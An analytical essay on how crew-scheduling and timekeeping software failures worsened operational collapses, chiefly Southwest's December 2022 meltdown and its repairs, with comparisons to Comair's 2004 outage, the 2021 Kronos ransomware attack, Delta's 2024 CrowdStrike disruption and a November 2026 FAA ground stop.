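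Late fixes can also create work. If every late fix strands another crew, the 240 changes that schedulers clear each hour create 240 new ones. The backlog then grows by 300 changes an hour and, after another 12 hours, reaches 4,320, or 18 hours' work. The backlog would never shrink, even if the storm ended and nothing else went wrong.

The real proportion was surely lower, but it needn't be very high to do damage. If half of the late fixes strand a crew, the schedulers clear a net 120 changes an hour, so the backlog keeps growing even after better weather has cut new changes from 300 an hour to 150. Southwest was in a similar position on Christmas Day, when the crew problem persisted despite better weather.

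By the same arithmetic, extra schedulers are more useful early, when a quarter more staff could clear 300 changes an hour and prevent any backlog. Once half of the fixes strand a crew, keeping up with 300 new changes an hour takes two and a half times the original staff. On December 25, Watterson wrote that more people alone could not solve the problem. That may have been true by then, but more people might have been enough on December 20.

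The schedulers also struggled to locate crews. Jordan had said at a press event in November that when the airline reassigned crew members, someone had to call them or find them in the airport, according to Schlangenstein and Beene (2022), in *‘We’re behind,’ Southwest CEO admitted just a month ago*. During the storm, pilots and flight attendants were calling in at the same time, and some posted screenshots of waits of eight hours or more. The software lacked the callers' locations, and they couldn't reach anyone who could enter them. As the records got worse, schedulers had to track people by hand, which tied up the telephones further.

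Trouble booking hotels made the disruption worse. Southwest's system for booking crew rooms couldn't handle so many late changes, and crews had to compete with stranded passengers for rooms. Many of the airline's 18,000 flight attendants had no hotel booking and slept on airport floors, their union told Fortune (2022). The pilots' union estimates that over 1,000 pilots were on duty for more than 15 hours. Crews must rest before they can fly again, so a missing hotel room could leave a flight without a crew the next day. More than 350 pilots finished their assignments away from their home base and had to make their own way back.

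Meanwhile, Southwest was moving 1,000 to 2,500 pilots a day as passengers, by the union's count. One spent five days on such trips without piloting a flight. Some were riding on flights that needed a pilot, but Southwest couldn't reassign them to the cockpit.

Murray adds that very few of the cancelled flights lacked an assigned captain and first officer at the time of cancellation, and takes this as proof that there were enough pilots. The number of pilots traveling as passengers supports that conclusion, but the assignments are weaker evidence because they came from the same records that no longer reliably showed where people were. A flight could have two pilots assigned to it when neither was there to fly it.

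### Deference to Baker, dependence on SkySolver

The best evidence of deference concerns Baker. Its plans accounted for aircraft and passengers but not crews, so supervisors relied on it too much if they adopted those plans without checking whether crews could fly them. Their training may have encouraged this. The group that built Baker had concluded that instinct often led to worse decisions, and it was adding defaults and simplifying the screens so that supervisors would use the program more often. Relying on Baker was probably good advice for ordinary storms, since on-time performance had improved and passengers were hearing of cancellations earlier.

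How far supervisors deferred to Baker in December 2022 is unclear. Deloitte stresses that people still weighed the trade-offs and made the decisions. Murray describes a plan that ignored crew availability but doesn't count how often supervisors changed Baker's proposals. Many of the damaging cancellations also had causes outside the software, such as fog or full gates. Deference to Baker would have done the most harm on December 22 and 23, when supervisors could still have checked a plan against the crew records. By Christmas Eve, they couldn't have found out which crews were available, even if they had wanted to take that into account.

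The later stages show little sign of automation bias. Dispatchers had stopped trusting what was on their screens and were asking the people in the cockpit for their employee numbers. Schedulers went through the records by hand instead of sticking with SkySolver's answers.

The evidence for dependence is much stronger. Southwest had no manual process that could work at the necessary scale. Its schedulers had the skill and authority to override the software, and they worked extra shifts over Christmas, but new disruptions made crew plans unusable faster than they could build them. They also had to switch from software to manual work while the airline was still flying, whereas Continental's staff had switched from paper to software in 2001 with every aircraft on the ground.

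Managers deferred to the tools in a looser sense, by judging them on their ordinary results. Southwest completed 99.1% of its flights in the fourth quarter of 2022, according to Watterson's figures, which evidently leave out the collapse. At the press event in November, he called the airline's scheduling system "the best in the world". Jordan said at the same event that the airline had outgrown its tools, so Southwest's executives didn't all hold the same mistaken belief about the software. A high completion rate in normal weeks didn't show what would happen if two large crew bases closed at once.

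### The October 2021 breakdown

Southwest had a similar but smaller meltdown 14 months earlier. On a Friday in October 2021, thunderstorms over Florida coincided with military exercises and a staff shortage at an air traffic control center (Catchpole, 2021, *Why Southwest Airlines suffered its big meltdown*). About half of Southwest's jets passed through Florida every day, and a quarter of its crew changes took place there (Fortune, 2021). By Saturday many crews and aircraft were at the wrong airports. The airline had too few spare pilots and jets to contain the problem and took until about Wednesday to recover. It cancelled over 2,200 flights, by the union's count, and lost $75 million.

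Southwest's 2021 failure closely resembled the one in 2022. Bad weather hit a region that about a quarter of the crew network depended on, and the cancellations continued after the weather had passed. The Air Current describes the 2021 failure as a major problem with the crew scheduling system.

Southwest was acutely short of crews in 2021, which may explain why the warning had less effect than it should have. An executive could reasonably conclude that the airline needed more people. Southwest added more than 11,600 employees in 2022, but that December it had the crews and still couldn't use them. With the staff shortage gone, the weakness in matching crews to flights was much easier to see.

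Southwest explored upgrades to its scheduling software throughout 2022, but The Air Current judged that the airline moved too slowly. On December 27, Brendan Conlon, the vice president of crew scheduling, wrote to employees that the company had long known the limits of its tools and planned to improve them in phases.

### The dispute over causes

The pilots' union and the two executives mostly agree on the sequence of events but blame different parts of it. Watterson's emphasis also changed between the crisis and the Senate hearing.

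| Account | Main cause | Role of the software |
|---|---|---|
| Murray, February 2023 | Poor storm preparation, outdated crew scheduling and managers who ignored years of warnings | Baker neglected crews, and Southwest's mix of systems couldn't handle mass close-in cancellations |
| Jordan, February 2023 | Weather, which became a problem of crew and aircraft routing | The routing problem overwhelmed technology that hadn't caused it |
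| Watterson, December 26, 2022 | Crews that the airline couldn't match to available aircraft | Southwest lacked a solver that could do the matching quickly and accurately |
| Watterson, February 2023 | Too little resilience in winter operations | The software kept running but couldn't work through a large backlog of broken pairings |

Both sides had interests at stake. Murray's union negotiates pilots' contracts, and Murray used the testimony to ask Southwest to compensate employees for lost profit-sharing. By the time of the hearing, shareholders had sued the company, claiming that it had hidden how outdated its technology was, according to KERA News' *'You were warned'* (2023). An executive who blamed old software would have helped the shareholders' case. Jordan had told employees on Christmas Day that a "lack of tools" was part of the trouble, but by February he was telling Axios that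 technology had not caused it. The earlier statements deserve somewhat more weight because the executives made them to their own staff before lawyers were much involved, although they also made them before anyone had studied what happened.

Murray says the union had been raising the problem since 2014. In November 2022 he predicted that a single thunderstorm or router failure could cause a complete meltdown. Watterson confirmed to the Senate that the union had warned executives and said the airline had acted on some of the warnings. Because Murray's prediction gave no date, it was bound to look right eventually, but it correctly identified the weak point, and Southwest had already seen an example in October 2021.

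Murray's other main argument is that other airlines succeeded with the same GE product. This is good evidence that the product could work, but it doesn't show that it would have worked at Southwest, which had customized its version and had a different kind of network. Southwest's aircraft generally fly from city to city instead of in and out of a hub. Samuel Engel, a consultant at ICF, told The Wall Street Journal that this makes problems in one part of the country hard to contain. A hub airline's crews pass through the same airport repeatedly, which makes it easier to locate them or find replacements.

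Neither side blamed the network. Murray told the Senate that the network was Southwest's strength and that the fault was in how the airline connected crews to aircraft. Jordan told investors in March 2023 that the business model and route network needed no structural change, according to Aviation Week's *Southwest Airlines Prepares For Next Winter With New Action Plan*.

At the hearing, Watterson called winter operations the root cause but conceded that the software "fell down, so to speak" (U.S. Senate Commerce Committee, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, 2023). He also agreed that other airlines had handled the same weather. With more deicing trucks, Southwest might have cancelled fewer flights and never overloaded its schedulers. It might also have had just a few bad days in Denver and Chicago if its solver could have cleared a backlog. Calling either problem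 the root cause is partly a choice about what to fix first. Watterson said a software fix would go live the next day, six weeks after the collapse, which suggests that SkySolver lacked one particular function rather than being flawed throughout.

The Department of Transportation's order penalized Southwest over refunds, flight notifications and customer service. The department had also been investigating whether Southwest scheduled more flights than it could realistically operate, but it closed that investigation as part of the settlement, without a finding either way.

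In an independent study, *Rare event modeling with self-regularized normalizing flows*, Dawson, Li and colleagues (2025) modeled Southwest's busiest airports as a set of queues, using public arrival and departure times from early December and the first four days of the disruption. The model estimates quantities that the airline doesn't publish, such as how many aircraft started each day at each airport. Among the four busiest airports, the model showed longer ground delays at Denver, Midway and Dallas, which had severe cold, and no significant increase at Las Vegas, which didn't.

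The study's main finding is a growing shortage of aircraft at Las Vegas, Dallas and Phoenix from the second day on. Las Vegas and Phoenix had no severe weather, but nearly half of the aircraft bound for them pass through Denver or Midway first. This supports the company's claim that the trouble began with the storm at a few airports, and offers a plausible explanation of how it spread to the others. It also suggests that the network's structure mattered more than either Murray or Jordan acknowledged.

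However, the model leaves out crews. In public flight data, a flight canceled for lack of pilots looks much like one canceled for lack of aircraft, so some of the aircraft shortages in the results may really be crew shortages. This may be true of Dallas, where Dawson and colleagues infer a shortage of aircraft but Watterson's message of December 24 describes Love Field as packed with parked planes.

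## Southwest's restart and repairs

On December 26, 2022, Southwest decided to cut its schedule from a holiday peak of about 4,000 flights a day to about 1,500. It flew the reduced schedule from December 27 to 29 and returned to a normal one on December 30, according to the airline's summary of its reviews (Southwest Airlines, 2023). The cut removed roughly 2,500 flights a day for three days, close to half of the 16,700 cancellations, though many of those flights would probably have been canceled anyway.

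### Why flying less helped

The toy airline shows how cancelling more flights can end a disruption. It cancels flight 2 one afternoon, which strands an aircraft and its crew in city B and leaves the next day's flight 1 without a crew. Suppose it also cancels the next day's flights 1 and 2 that evening. Flight 1 no longer needs a crew, so the reserve crew stays free. In the morning, the stranded crew flies its aircraft back to A without passengers. A day later, the aircraft and crews are where the timetable requires, and the airline can run all four flights again.

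Southwest did this on a much larger scale. Watterson, its chief operating officer, told the Senate that the three days gave the airline time to move crews and aircraft where it needed them. Cancelling flights in advance also gave crew schedulers one large batch of changes instead of a stream of late ones.

The earlier backlog example suggests why the timing mattered. Flying less helps mainly because it gives the repairs time to take effect. In that example, 300 new crew changes arrive each hour and schedulers clear 240. If half of the late fixes strand another crew, the backlog reaches 2,880 changes after a day. Cutting the schedule from 4,000 flights to 1,500 might reduce new changes to about 112 an hour. If half of the fixes still came too late, the backlog would shrink by only about eight changes an hour and take more than two weeks to clear. If every fix came in time, it would shrink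 by 128 an hour and clear in less than a day.

Schedulers can also skip part of the backlog after a cut, because they need to work out only where a cancelled flight's crew is now, not who should have flown it. But the example leaves out the work the cut itself created by breaking many pairings at once.

### The union's case against the cut

Murray, the pilots' union leader, told the Senate that Southwest had chosen to "cut with an axe". By his account, managers cancelled any flight they considered uncrewed instead of requiring dispatchers to consider which crews were available. A cancelled flight disrupts the crews due to fly the same aircraft later, so the cancellations caused more missed connections. They also made more pilots deadhead, or fly as passengers, often later than originally planned, in seats that stranded customers needed. The union counted over 10,000 deadhead trips during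 the disruption, with 1,000 to 2,500 pilots deadheading each day.

Southwest also flew 517 aircraft without passengers to reposition them, many on routes where it had cancelled the scheduled flight. Stranded customers watched empty planes leave for the cities they were trying to reach. Some of these planes may have had to fly empty, because Southwest was having trouble getting pilots and flight attendants to the same place, and a plane cannot carry passengers without flight attendants. It is unknown how many of the 517 flew empty for this reason.

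Watterson defended the cut for the company, saying that the airline ran very smoothly at the reduced level and then returned to a full schedule with few problems. This is strong evidence that a large cut was better than another week of improvising. It doesn't refute Murray's complaint, because a cut that spared the flights with crews in place might have ended the disruption just as soon and stranded fewer people.

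By December 26, such a selective cut would have been hard to make. The crew records were so far behind that a flight marked as uncrewed might have had a crew waiting at the gate, or vice versa. Cancelling flights based on those records meant deferring to data the schedulers knew was poor, but they had little else to use for thousands of flights over the next three days. Murray's criticism is more persuasive for December 22 or 23, when the records were better and the backlog was smaller. A cut made then might also have been shorter.

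### What the reviews found

Southwest hired the consultancy Oliver Wyman for an outside review. The consultants drew on more than 50 interviews with union representatives and employees, visited key airports and examined performance data. Southwest combined their findings with its own in a published summary, so the public knows the outside review mostly through the company's account. Murray had asked for the union's experts to take part, and said a one-hour debrief with the union president would not be enough.

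The summary lists three root causes. Key airports had too little winter equipment, and outdoor staff needed frequent relief from the cold. Waves of last-minute cancellations forced schedulers into manual work that was too slow. Poor communication between departments created bottlenecks. Schedulers turned to manual work when their tools could no longer help them, so software is part of the second cause, although the summary doesn't list it separately.

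### The software update of February 2023

At the Senate hearing on February 9, 2023, Watterson announced a crew-software fix that had already gone through two rounds of testing. It would let the solver work through a large backlog of broken pairings after a mass cancellation. A backlog is harder to solve than the same number of separate problems because two stranded crews may be able to staff the same flight, and two flights may need the same reserve crew. Southwest kept the rest of its scheduling technology, according to The Banner's *Southwest official on December service meltdown*.

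The supplier also offered the new function to other airlines, which suggests that the gap was in the shared product and not only in Southwest's customized version. This weakens Murray's argument that other airlines had used the same software without trouble. Those airlines may never have had a backlog large enough to expose the gap.

Maria Cantwell, the senator leading the hearing, asked whether the same storm would have a different outcome if it hit a week later. Watterson promised only that the technology "would not stop functioning", and even that depended on up-to-date crew records. He said preparing for winter would take longer.

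Several cheaper repairs could help schedulers learn where crew members are and keep those records current, whichever solver they use. Southwest trained a group of employees to call in to help the crew schedulers at the first sign of a backlog. It also began upgrading the crew phone system and the electronic system that notifies crew members of changes and records their acknowledgements.

Southwest still depended on its crew software. One stated aim of the update was to reduce the need for manual work, so schedulers would get less practice at it. The airline also began writing a playbook on when and how to use the new solutions. Such guidance can save time. Continental's recovery programs worked well after September 11, 2001, but according to InformationWeek, the staff had little experience with them and first tried to plan the restart by hand.

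### Connecting aircraft and crews

Southwest first linked aircraft and crew planning through an organizational change, putting the teams that plan the network and the teams that run it each day under one senior leader. It also began upgrading dashboards to give the control center, the airports and crew scheduling a better view of the operation. In March, Southwest Airlines (2023) announced that it would better integrate its decisions and optimization for aircraft and crew recovery.

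By December 2025, Southwest had spent $112.4 million on its control center, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025). This paid for optimizers for aircraft and crew recovery, tools for flight planning and gate use, and a modernized system for controlling aircraft movements. It is unclear whether the new optimizers solve aircraft and crews together, as Lufthansa's system does, or only exchange information. If they only exchange information, supervisors might still adopt an aircraft plan before anyone knows whether crews can fly it, which was Murray's complaint about Baker.

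Southwest also changed how managers decide when to act. On Christmas Day in 2022, Watterson thought the worst might be over. Southwest now has a dashboard of early warning signs, such as impending last-minute cancellations, with preset thresholds for when to escalate the response. Managers who follow the thresholds are deferring to a rule, but it is one they wrote earlier, when they had time to think.

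### Repairs outside the software

Most of the other repairs had nothing to do with scheduling. Southwest bought deicing trucks, including some with closed cabs for extreme cold, 200 covers to protect engines from ice, and 16 heaters for ground equipment. It also planned more deicing pads in Dallas, Denver, Chicago and Nashville. Of the 13 items in its action plan, six concerned winter operations and only two directly concerned solvers.

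| Type of repair | Main changes |
|---|---|
| Solvers | Repairing a backlog of broken pairings; closer links between recovery tools |
| Other software and communications | Crew notifications, phone systems, dashboards, a weather application for deicing |
| Staffing and organization | Extra help for crew schedulers, a review of winter staffing, one leader for planning and daily operations |
| Equipment | Deicing trucks, pads and fluid, engine covers, heaters |

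The equipment may still protect the crew schedule. If aircraft can keep leaving Denver in a snowstorm, fewer crews miss the start of their pairings and the solver has less to repair. Airline Weekly's *Southwest Airlines Bulks Up Winter Weather Prep to Prevent Another Holiday Meltdown* expressed doubt that equipment was enough and quoted a critic who traced the collapse to chronic shortages of ground staff. It presented Delta as the model of a reliable airline, although Delta was also slow to recover from a disruption in July 2024.

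Southwest often cited its $1.3 billion technology budget for 2023, about 25% more than it had spent in 2019. The budget covers maintenance as well as upgrades, and many of the projects predate the collapse. In its first-quarter results, Southwest Airlines (2023) put that year's capital spending related to the disruption at "tens of millions" of dollars.

### What the collapse cost

The collapse cost Southwest about $1.2 billion before tax. The airline first reported a cost of about $800 million, according to Arkansas Online's *Southwest unveils comeback plan*, and then another $380 million for the first quarter of 2023. About $325 million of the $380 million was lost revenue, because customers cancelled return trips and bookings for January and February slowed. Southwest later spent $112.4 million on its control center, less than a tenth of what the collapse cost.

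Passengers received over $600 million in refunds and reimbursements, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023). Southwest treated every disruption between December 24 and January 2 as within its control, so it paid reasonable hotel and meal claims even when weather caused the disruption. These payments overlap with the company's own cost figures, so adding the two would count some of the money twice.

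The department's $140 million penalty in December 2023 was 30 times larger than any it had previously imposed for consumer protection violations. Southwest settled without agreeing with the findings, according to ch-aviation's *Southwest hit with 140mn fine after storm cancellations*. The airline had to pay only $35 million to the Treasury. The department credited $33 million for frequent flyer points that Southwest had already given to passengers. It offset the remaining $72 million against a $90 million voucher program, which runs until April 2027 and under which passengers who arrive at least three hours late for reasons within the airline's control can get $75 each.

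In December 2025, the department cancelled Southwest's last payment, of $11 million, and instead credited the airline for its spending on its control center. Southwest therefore paid the Treasury $24 million. To justify the credit, the department cited Southwest's rise among the ten largest US airlines between 2022 and the first nine months of 2025, from sixth to third for punctuality and from eighth to third for the share of flights completed.

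The department attributes this improvement to the investments, but the rankings are weak evidence for that. Southwest was already third for punctuality in January 2023 and second for the first quarter, before it had completed most of the repairs. The 2022 completion figure also includes the collapse, so some improvement was likely in any year without another collapse. More importantly, rankings mostly reflect ordinary days, and Southwest had also done well on ordinary days before December 2022.

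### The ground stop of November 2026

A better test is how Southwest copes when many flights are disrupted at once. The first such test came in January 2023, when a failure at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) briefly stopped departures nationwide. Watterson said the airline had used some of its new measures then, but the crew software update was still a month away.

A larger test came on Friday, November 13, 2026, when a flood of data disrupted air traffic control radar and communications while a contractor was replacing old copper telecommunications lines with fiber. The FAA stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours, until about 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. It was the longest stoppage in 25 years, according to ABC News' *What to know about flights after the US nationwide ground stop* (2026).

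The cancellations continued through the weekend. Lin (2026), in *'Walkie-talkie and paper just doesn’t cut it anymore'*, gives FlightAware's counts for flights within, into or out of the United States:

| Day | Cancelled flights |
|---|---|
| Friday, November 13 | 9,201 |
| Saturday, November 14 | 6,698 |
| Sunday, November 15 (by evening) | 1,956 |

The total, about 17,850, is only slightly more than Southwest alone cancelled in 2022. Restoring the schedules took longer than reopening the airspace because aircraft and crews were in the wrong cities. Ground crews also had trouble, according to Javier Vidal, whose company sells software for coordinating them. Airlines usually assign ground crews by scheduled arrival times, so when one aircraft lands late and another early, the same workers may be needed at both at the same time.

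Even so, the numbers fell quickly. On Sunday, 5.2% of scheduled US departures were cancelled, compared with a usual 3.4%. Dallas/Fort Worth led the country in cancellations on Monday, as Marocco, Muzinga and Castillo (2026), in *DFW Airport leads nation in cancellations as Friday's ground stop fallout continues*, reported. By Wednesday, the disruption was over, according to Cudahy (2026), in *Is air travel ready for Thanksgiving?*

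FlightAware's totals combine all airlines, so they can't show whether Southwest recovered faster than its competitors. They do rule out a collapse as large as the one in 2022 two days after the stop. All airlines together had cancelled fewer than 2,000 flights by Sunday evening, while Southwest alone cancelled about 2,500 on each day of its 2022 schedule cut.

Airport figures don't settle the comparison either. *FAA Ground Stop* (Cartwright, 2026) lists New York's JFK, Dallas/Fort Worth, Atlanta, Charlotte and Boston among the airports with the most cancellations on Sunday. Dallas/Fort Worth and Charlotte are hubs for American and Atlanta is one for Delta, but busy airports usually have more cancellations, and several airlines use each of them. The airlines' free rebooking offers are no better a measure. Southwest's covered trips through Monday and United's only through Sunday, but that difference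 may reflect how generous each airline wanted to be.

Even a count of each airline's cancellations could mislead. An airline with many evening departures would lose more flights on Friday through no fault of its own. One that cancelled heavily on Saturday might be losing track of its crews, or might be clearing its schedule to recover by Sunday, as Southwest did in 2022. Telling these cases apart would require each airline's cancellations as a share of its schedule, the notice it gave, and the number of flights it cancelled for lack of a crew. National figures are only weak evidence of how much notice airlines gave. Cirium, an aviation data firm, listed 3,262 of Saturday's US departures as cancelled or not flying by 8:30 a.m., according to Airways' *U.S. Flight Disruption Continues After FAA Lifts Ground Stop*. This is about half of FlightAware's final count for the day, so many cancellations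 may have come later, although FlightAware also includes flights from abroad.

The ground stop produced the sudden mass of broken pairings that the 2023 update was meant to handle, but in other ways it was easier than the 2022 storm. Aircraft already in the air could land, the stop ended everywhere at the same time, and ice hadn't disabled the equipment at two of Southwest's largest crew bases. A storm that closed Denver and Midway together for a day and a half would be a much closer test of the repairs.

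## Three outages: Comair in 2004, Kronos in 2021, Delta in 2024

Southwest's crew software kept running in December 2022, so people can still argue about how far staff trusted it. In three other failures, the software stopped. Comair, a regional airline, lost its crew system on Christmas Eve 2004. In December 2021, about 2,000 employers lost a Kronos service that recorded working hours. In July 2024, a faulty security update crashed computers at Delta Air Lines. People had no output to defer to during these outages, so the cases show more clearly how much they depended on the software and how much of the work they could do without it.

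The programs that mattered most kept records rather than optimizing schedules. An airline can crew a flight without an optimizer, but it can't do so legally unless somebody knows which pilots are in town and how many hours they have worked.

### Comair's monthly limit

Comair, which belonged to Delta, used small jets to operate about 1,145 flights a day, most of them out of Cincinnati and back. All of its 1,800 pilots and 1,000 flight attendants were based there. Schedulers managed crew assignments in TRACK, a program Comair had leased from SBS International since 1986, and used it to check each assignment against union contracts and federal limits on flying and rest.

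A storm reached Cincinnati on December 22, 2004, and left the airport under five inches of compacted ice and four inches of snow. Ramp workers needed 8 to 12 hours to dig out one aircraft by hand. Comair flew 56% of its schedule on December 22, 17% the next day and 39% on Christmas Eve.

In *Review of December 2004 Holiday Air Travel Disruptions*, the US Transportation Department's inspector general (Mead, 2005) reports that schedulers made about 6,200 changes to crew trips in those three days. At about 10 p.m. on December 24, TRACK reached 32,000 trip transactions for the month and shut down. SBS's programmers had written the limit into the code, but by 2004 neither Comair nor SBS knew it was there.

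Within days of the outage, a post on Bugtraq (2004), a mailing list about software security, offered a guess about why the limit was 32,000. To save memory, programmers of the period often stored whole numbers in 16 bits, and a 16-bit number that can also be negative goes no higher than 32,767. Someone at SBS may have chosen a round figure just below that. Mead didn't confirm the guess, and one detail slightly complicates it. According to *Bound to Fail*, an investigation of the outage by the technology magazine CIO, the program measured time in minutes from the start of the month, which can reach 44,640, so it must have stored at least some numbers in another way.

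The limit of 32,000 transactions a month had probably looked generous in the 1980s. Comair had 25 planes in 1984, but twenty years later it had 164 jets and averaged 25,800 transactions a month, or 81% of the limit. Adding the storm's 6,200 changes to that average gives 32,000, so Comair had apparently used up a normal month's transactions by December 21, with ten days left in the month. The same storm in the first week of a month might not have caused an outage.

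An SBS spokesman, quoted in Internet News' *Feds To Probe Comair After Computer Outage*, blamed the storm and the demands that Comair had placed on the program. The storm determined when the program failed, but Comair's normal workload had grown so close to the program's limit that another bad month would probably have reached it.

### Why Comair still used a program from 1986

Comair first discussed replacing TRACK in 1997. SBS offered a newer program, but a crew supervisor who had used it at another airline disliked it, and the people at the meeting decided to wait for something better. A 1998 plan called for retiring TRACK and moving to a new vendor in 2000. Then preparing computers for the year 2000 took priority, the director in charge of IT left, and Delta bought the airline. Comair's pilots went on strike for 89 days in 2001, and the September 11 attacks cut the industry's income.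 Later talks with one vendor broke down over price. Comair signed a contract with Sabre, another software company, in June 2004. It was testing the replacement when the storm came and expected to switch over the following summer.

None of the delays in replacing TRACK was foolish on its own. The schedulers had become skilled with the program, and it had worked for 18 years. The airline's habits had also come to depend on it. Comair's pilot contract defined a working day in TRACK's unit, the minute of the month, so a new program would have affected the contract as well as the computers.

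CIO faults Comair and Delta for never properly analyzing the risk. An analysis might well have missed the limit, which even the vendor didn't know about. A manager could more usefully have asked what Comair would do if TRACK stopped for a day, whatever the reason.

### Crewing flights on paper

CIO says that Comair had no backup system, but Mead describes one. Staff kept the most important scheduling data outside TRACK and could use it to assign crews on paper. They had saved seven flights this way during a four-hour power cut in January 2004. A 2007 order by the U.S. Department of Transportation says instead that staff crewed seven flights by hand on the night of December 24, so one account may have attached the number to the wrong outage. Either way, the paper system had handled seven flights, and Comair had 1,100 to crew on Christmas Day.

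The January power cut was also a much easier test. When computers fail for a few hours on an ordinary day, most crews can keep their existing assignments, and schedulers only deal with exceptions. After three days of ice and cancellations, nearly every crew needed a new assignment. A paper system is limited by how many changes a few people can work out and check in an hour, and TRACK had stopped because there were so many changes.

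Early on Christmas morning, Comair's managers chose what they called a "clean slate" and cancelled all of the day's flights. Three late flights from the previous evening still left, to get children traveling alone out of Cincinnati. Comair and SBS copied December's data to another server, returned TRACK to its state on December 21, and entered transactions only for flights that had flown since then. Leaving out the cancelled flights brought the transaction count back to about 25,800, and TRACK was running again by 10 p.m., a day after it had stopped.

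This repair also gave Comair usable records, because schedulers needed the crews' locations and hours worked, not the cancelled plans. There was less to enter because only a little over a third of the flights scheduled during the storm had operated, and the crews' locations and hours hardly changed on December 25 because almost nothing flew. Continental had the same advantage when it restarted in September 2001.

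But the crews were still in the wrong places. From December 26 to 28, Comair cancelled or delayed about 2,800 of its 3,400 flights, and it didn't return to full operation until the 29th. The outage doesn't explain all of this disruption. Comair was flying well under half its schedule before TRACK stopped, and Southwest's experience in 2022 suggests that disruption can last several days after a storm even when the software keeps running. Mead's team also relied on Comair's data without verifying it.

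CIO puts the cost to Comair and Delta at $20 million, compared with Comair's operating profit of $25.7 million in the third quarter of 2004. The week's cancellations affected about 191,000 passengers. Removing the limit would have taken weeks of programming, so SBS duplicated part of TRACK to give pilots and flight attendants separate limits of 32,000 each. Comair also began checking the monthly count every day.

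The Transportation Department later penalized Comair because staff had told some stranded passengers that the weather was to blame and refused them hotel vouchers. Comair argued that a hidden defect in another company's program was beyond its control. The department replied that Comair had a backup procedure, so it had evidently foreseen that the system might fail, even if it couldn't have predicted how. It added that hiring a vendor to maintain the system didn't relieve the airline of responsibility. The penalty was only $75,000, of which the department agreed to forgive $50,000 after a year without similar violations. It let Comair spend the other $25,000 on extra benefits for passengers.

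### Kronos: paying people without their time records

Ultimate Kronos Group (UKG) hosted scheduling and timekeeping programs for its customers in a service called Kronos Private Cloud. On Saturday, December 11, 2021, UKG noticed unusual activity there, which turned out to be ransomware, malicious software that locks up data until the owner pays. The failed programs included Workforce Central, TeleStaff and versions for hospitals and banks, according to the American Hospital Association (2021). H-ISAC (2021), a group that shares security warnings among health organizations, relayed UKG's warning that restoring the service might take several weeks and its advice that customers use other procedures in the meantime.

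HR Brew's *One month since a ransomware attack, Kronos clients are still struggling* (2022) puts the number of Kronos clients at 2,000. Sullivan's *Hackers disrupt payroll for thousands of employers* (2022) reports that the attack affected about eight million employees, including nurses across the country, 20,000 transit workers in the New York area, and staff at FedEx and Whole Foods.

Unlike Comair, these employers mostly kept operating. A hospital ward can get through a week on a handwritten schedule, because its manager knows the nurses and can see who has turned up. Paying everyone correctly was harder, because wages depend on the exact hours worked, with extra for nights, holidays and overtime. Employers had relied on Kronos to record those hours, so some managers guessed them and others asked the staff.

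| Substitute | Who used it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Employees report their own hours | Most of Santa Fe's 1,500 city employees, on spreadsheets; others by email or online form | Someone has to enter every record again later |
| Pay for scheduled hours | Some employers that estimated hours | Leaves out overtime and swapped shifts |
| Repeat an earlier paycheck | Community Medical Center in Missoula, Montana | Leaves out whatever has changed since |
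| Pay basic wages at once, extras later | A hospital that kept timesheets by hand | Extra pay arrives late |

The last example comes from NADDI's *3 local hospitals impacted by Kronos Private Cloud ransomware attack*. Korn reported in *Kronos ransomware attack could impact employee paychecks and timesheets for weeks* that some employers also went back to paper checks.

Repeating an earlier paycheck was quick, but the timing made it a poor estimate of what employees were owed. The hospital in Missoula copied one from early December, before the Christmas holidays and in the first weeks of the omicron wave of COVID-19. Employees who then worked extra shifts were not paid for them at first. The state's nurses' association said more than 250 nurses had missed pay. Employees of a University of Florida hospital system in Jacksonville said they had gone six weeks without overtime or holiday pay.

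An employer that repeats a paycheck is treating an old record as current. Southwest's software did the same with crew records, but the payroll offices knew their records were old and could correct the result later. A hospital, for example, can pay December's overtime in February, while an airline has no way to make up a missed December 24 flight two months later. The late pay still mattered to workers who had rent due in January.

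UKG expected to have its systems back by the end of January, about seven weeks after the attack, but the records from those weeks would still be missing. Sullivan found finance and personnel departments facing weeks of extra work to enter handwritten records into Kronos, and some expected to be late with employees' tax forms. Cleveland, which had estimated hours for its 8,000 employees, set up a "war room" to reconcile their pay. HR Brew reports that Kronos couldn't provide a backup of at least one client's earlier data.

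By mid-January, employees had begun to sue. Larry Kroeck, a cafeteria worker at a Pittsburgh hospital who was missing 54 hours of pay, sued both UKG and the hospital. According to the lawsuit, supervisors said 2,000 others had the same problem and nothing could be done. Federal law required employers to correct the underpayments when they could, regardless of whose computers had failed. The Transportation Department had similarly held Comair responsible for its vendor's program. A separate class action in Florida sought more than $5 million over the exposure of personal data, and New York's transit authority was preparing its own legal case.

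The total damage is hard to estimate because so much of it was staff time. John Riggi of the American Hospital Association pointed out that a clinical manager who is sorting out timesheets isn't managing patient care. Many hospitals were already short of staff that winter.

### Delta and its rivals

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to Falcon, a program that protects computers against attacks. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Several airlines used Falcon, but Delta had by far the most trouble. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026) reports that Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while United cancelled about 1,500. Delta also delayed more than 10,000 flights, according to Travel Weekly's *DOT ends inquiry of CrowdStrike crash that plagued Delta*.

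American and United were nearly back to normal within three days, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. Delta's disruption therefore lasted less than twice as long as United's but involved more than four times as many cancellations. The two airlines are similar in size, so size and duration alone don't explain the gap.

Delta said at the time that one of its crew-tracking tools couldn't process all the changes the shutdown had caused. Southwest had a similar backlog, though it began with a storm rather than a computer failure. The explanation is Delta's own, and there is little independent evidence on how large its backlog was or how long it lasted.

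In the argument over blame, Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said the airline depended on Windows more than its competitors did, according to Fortune (2024). CrowdStrike and Microsoft said Delta's technology was outdated and the airline had refused their help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Bastian said CrowdStrike had offered nothing beyond free consulting advice. CrowdStrike said its chief executive, George Kurtz, had contacted Bastian personally and received no reply.

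The Transportation Department investigated why Delta took longer to recover than other airlines, which might have settled some of this. It closed the case in November 2025 without a penalty, and the decision became public the following June (Shepardson, 2026, *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown sparked by CrowdStrike*). The department's statement covered refunds, baggage and help for passengers with disabilities, but did not explain the slow recovery.

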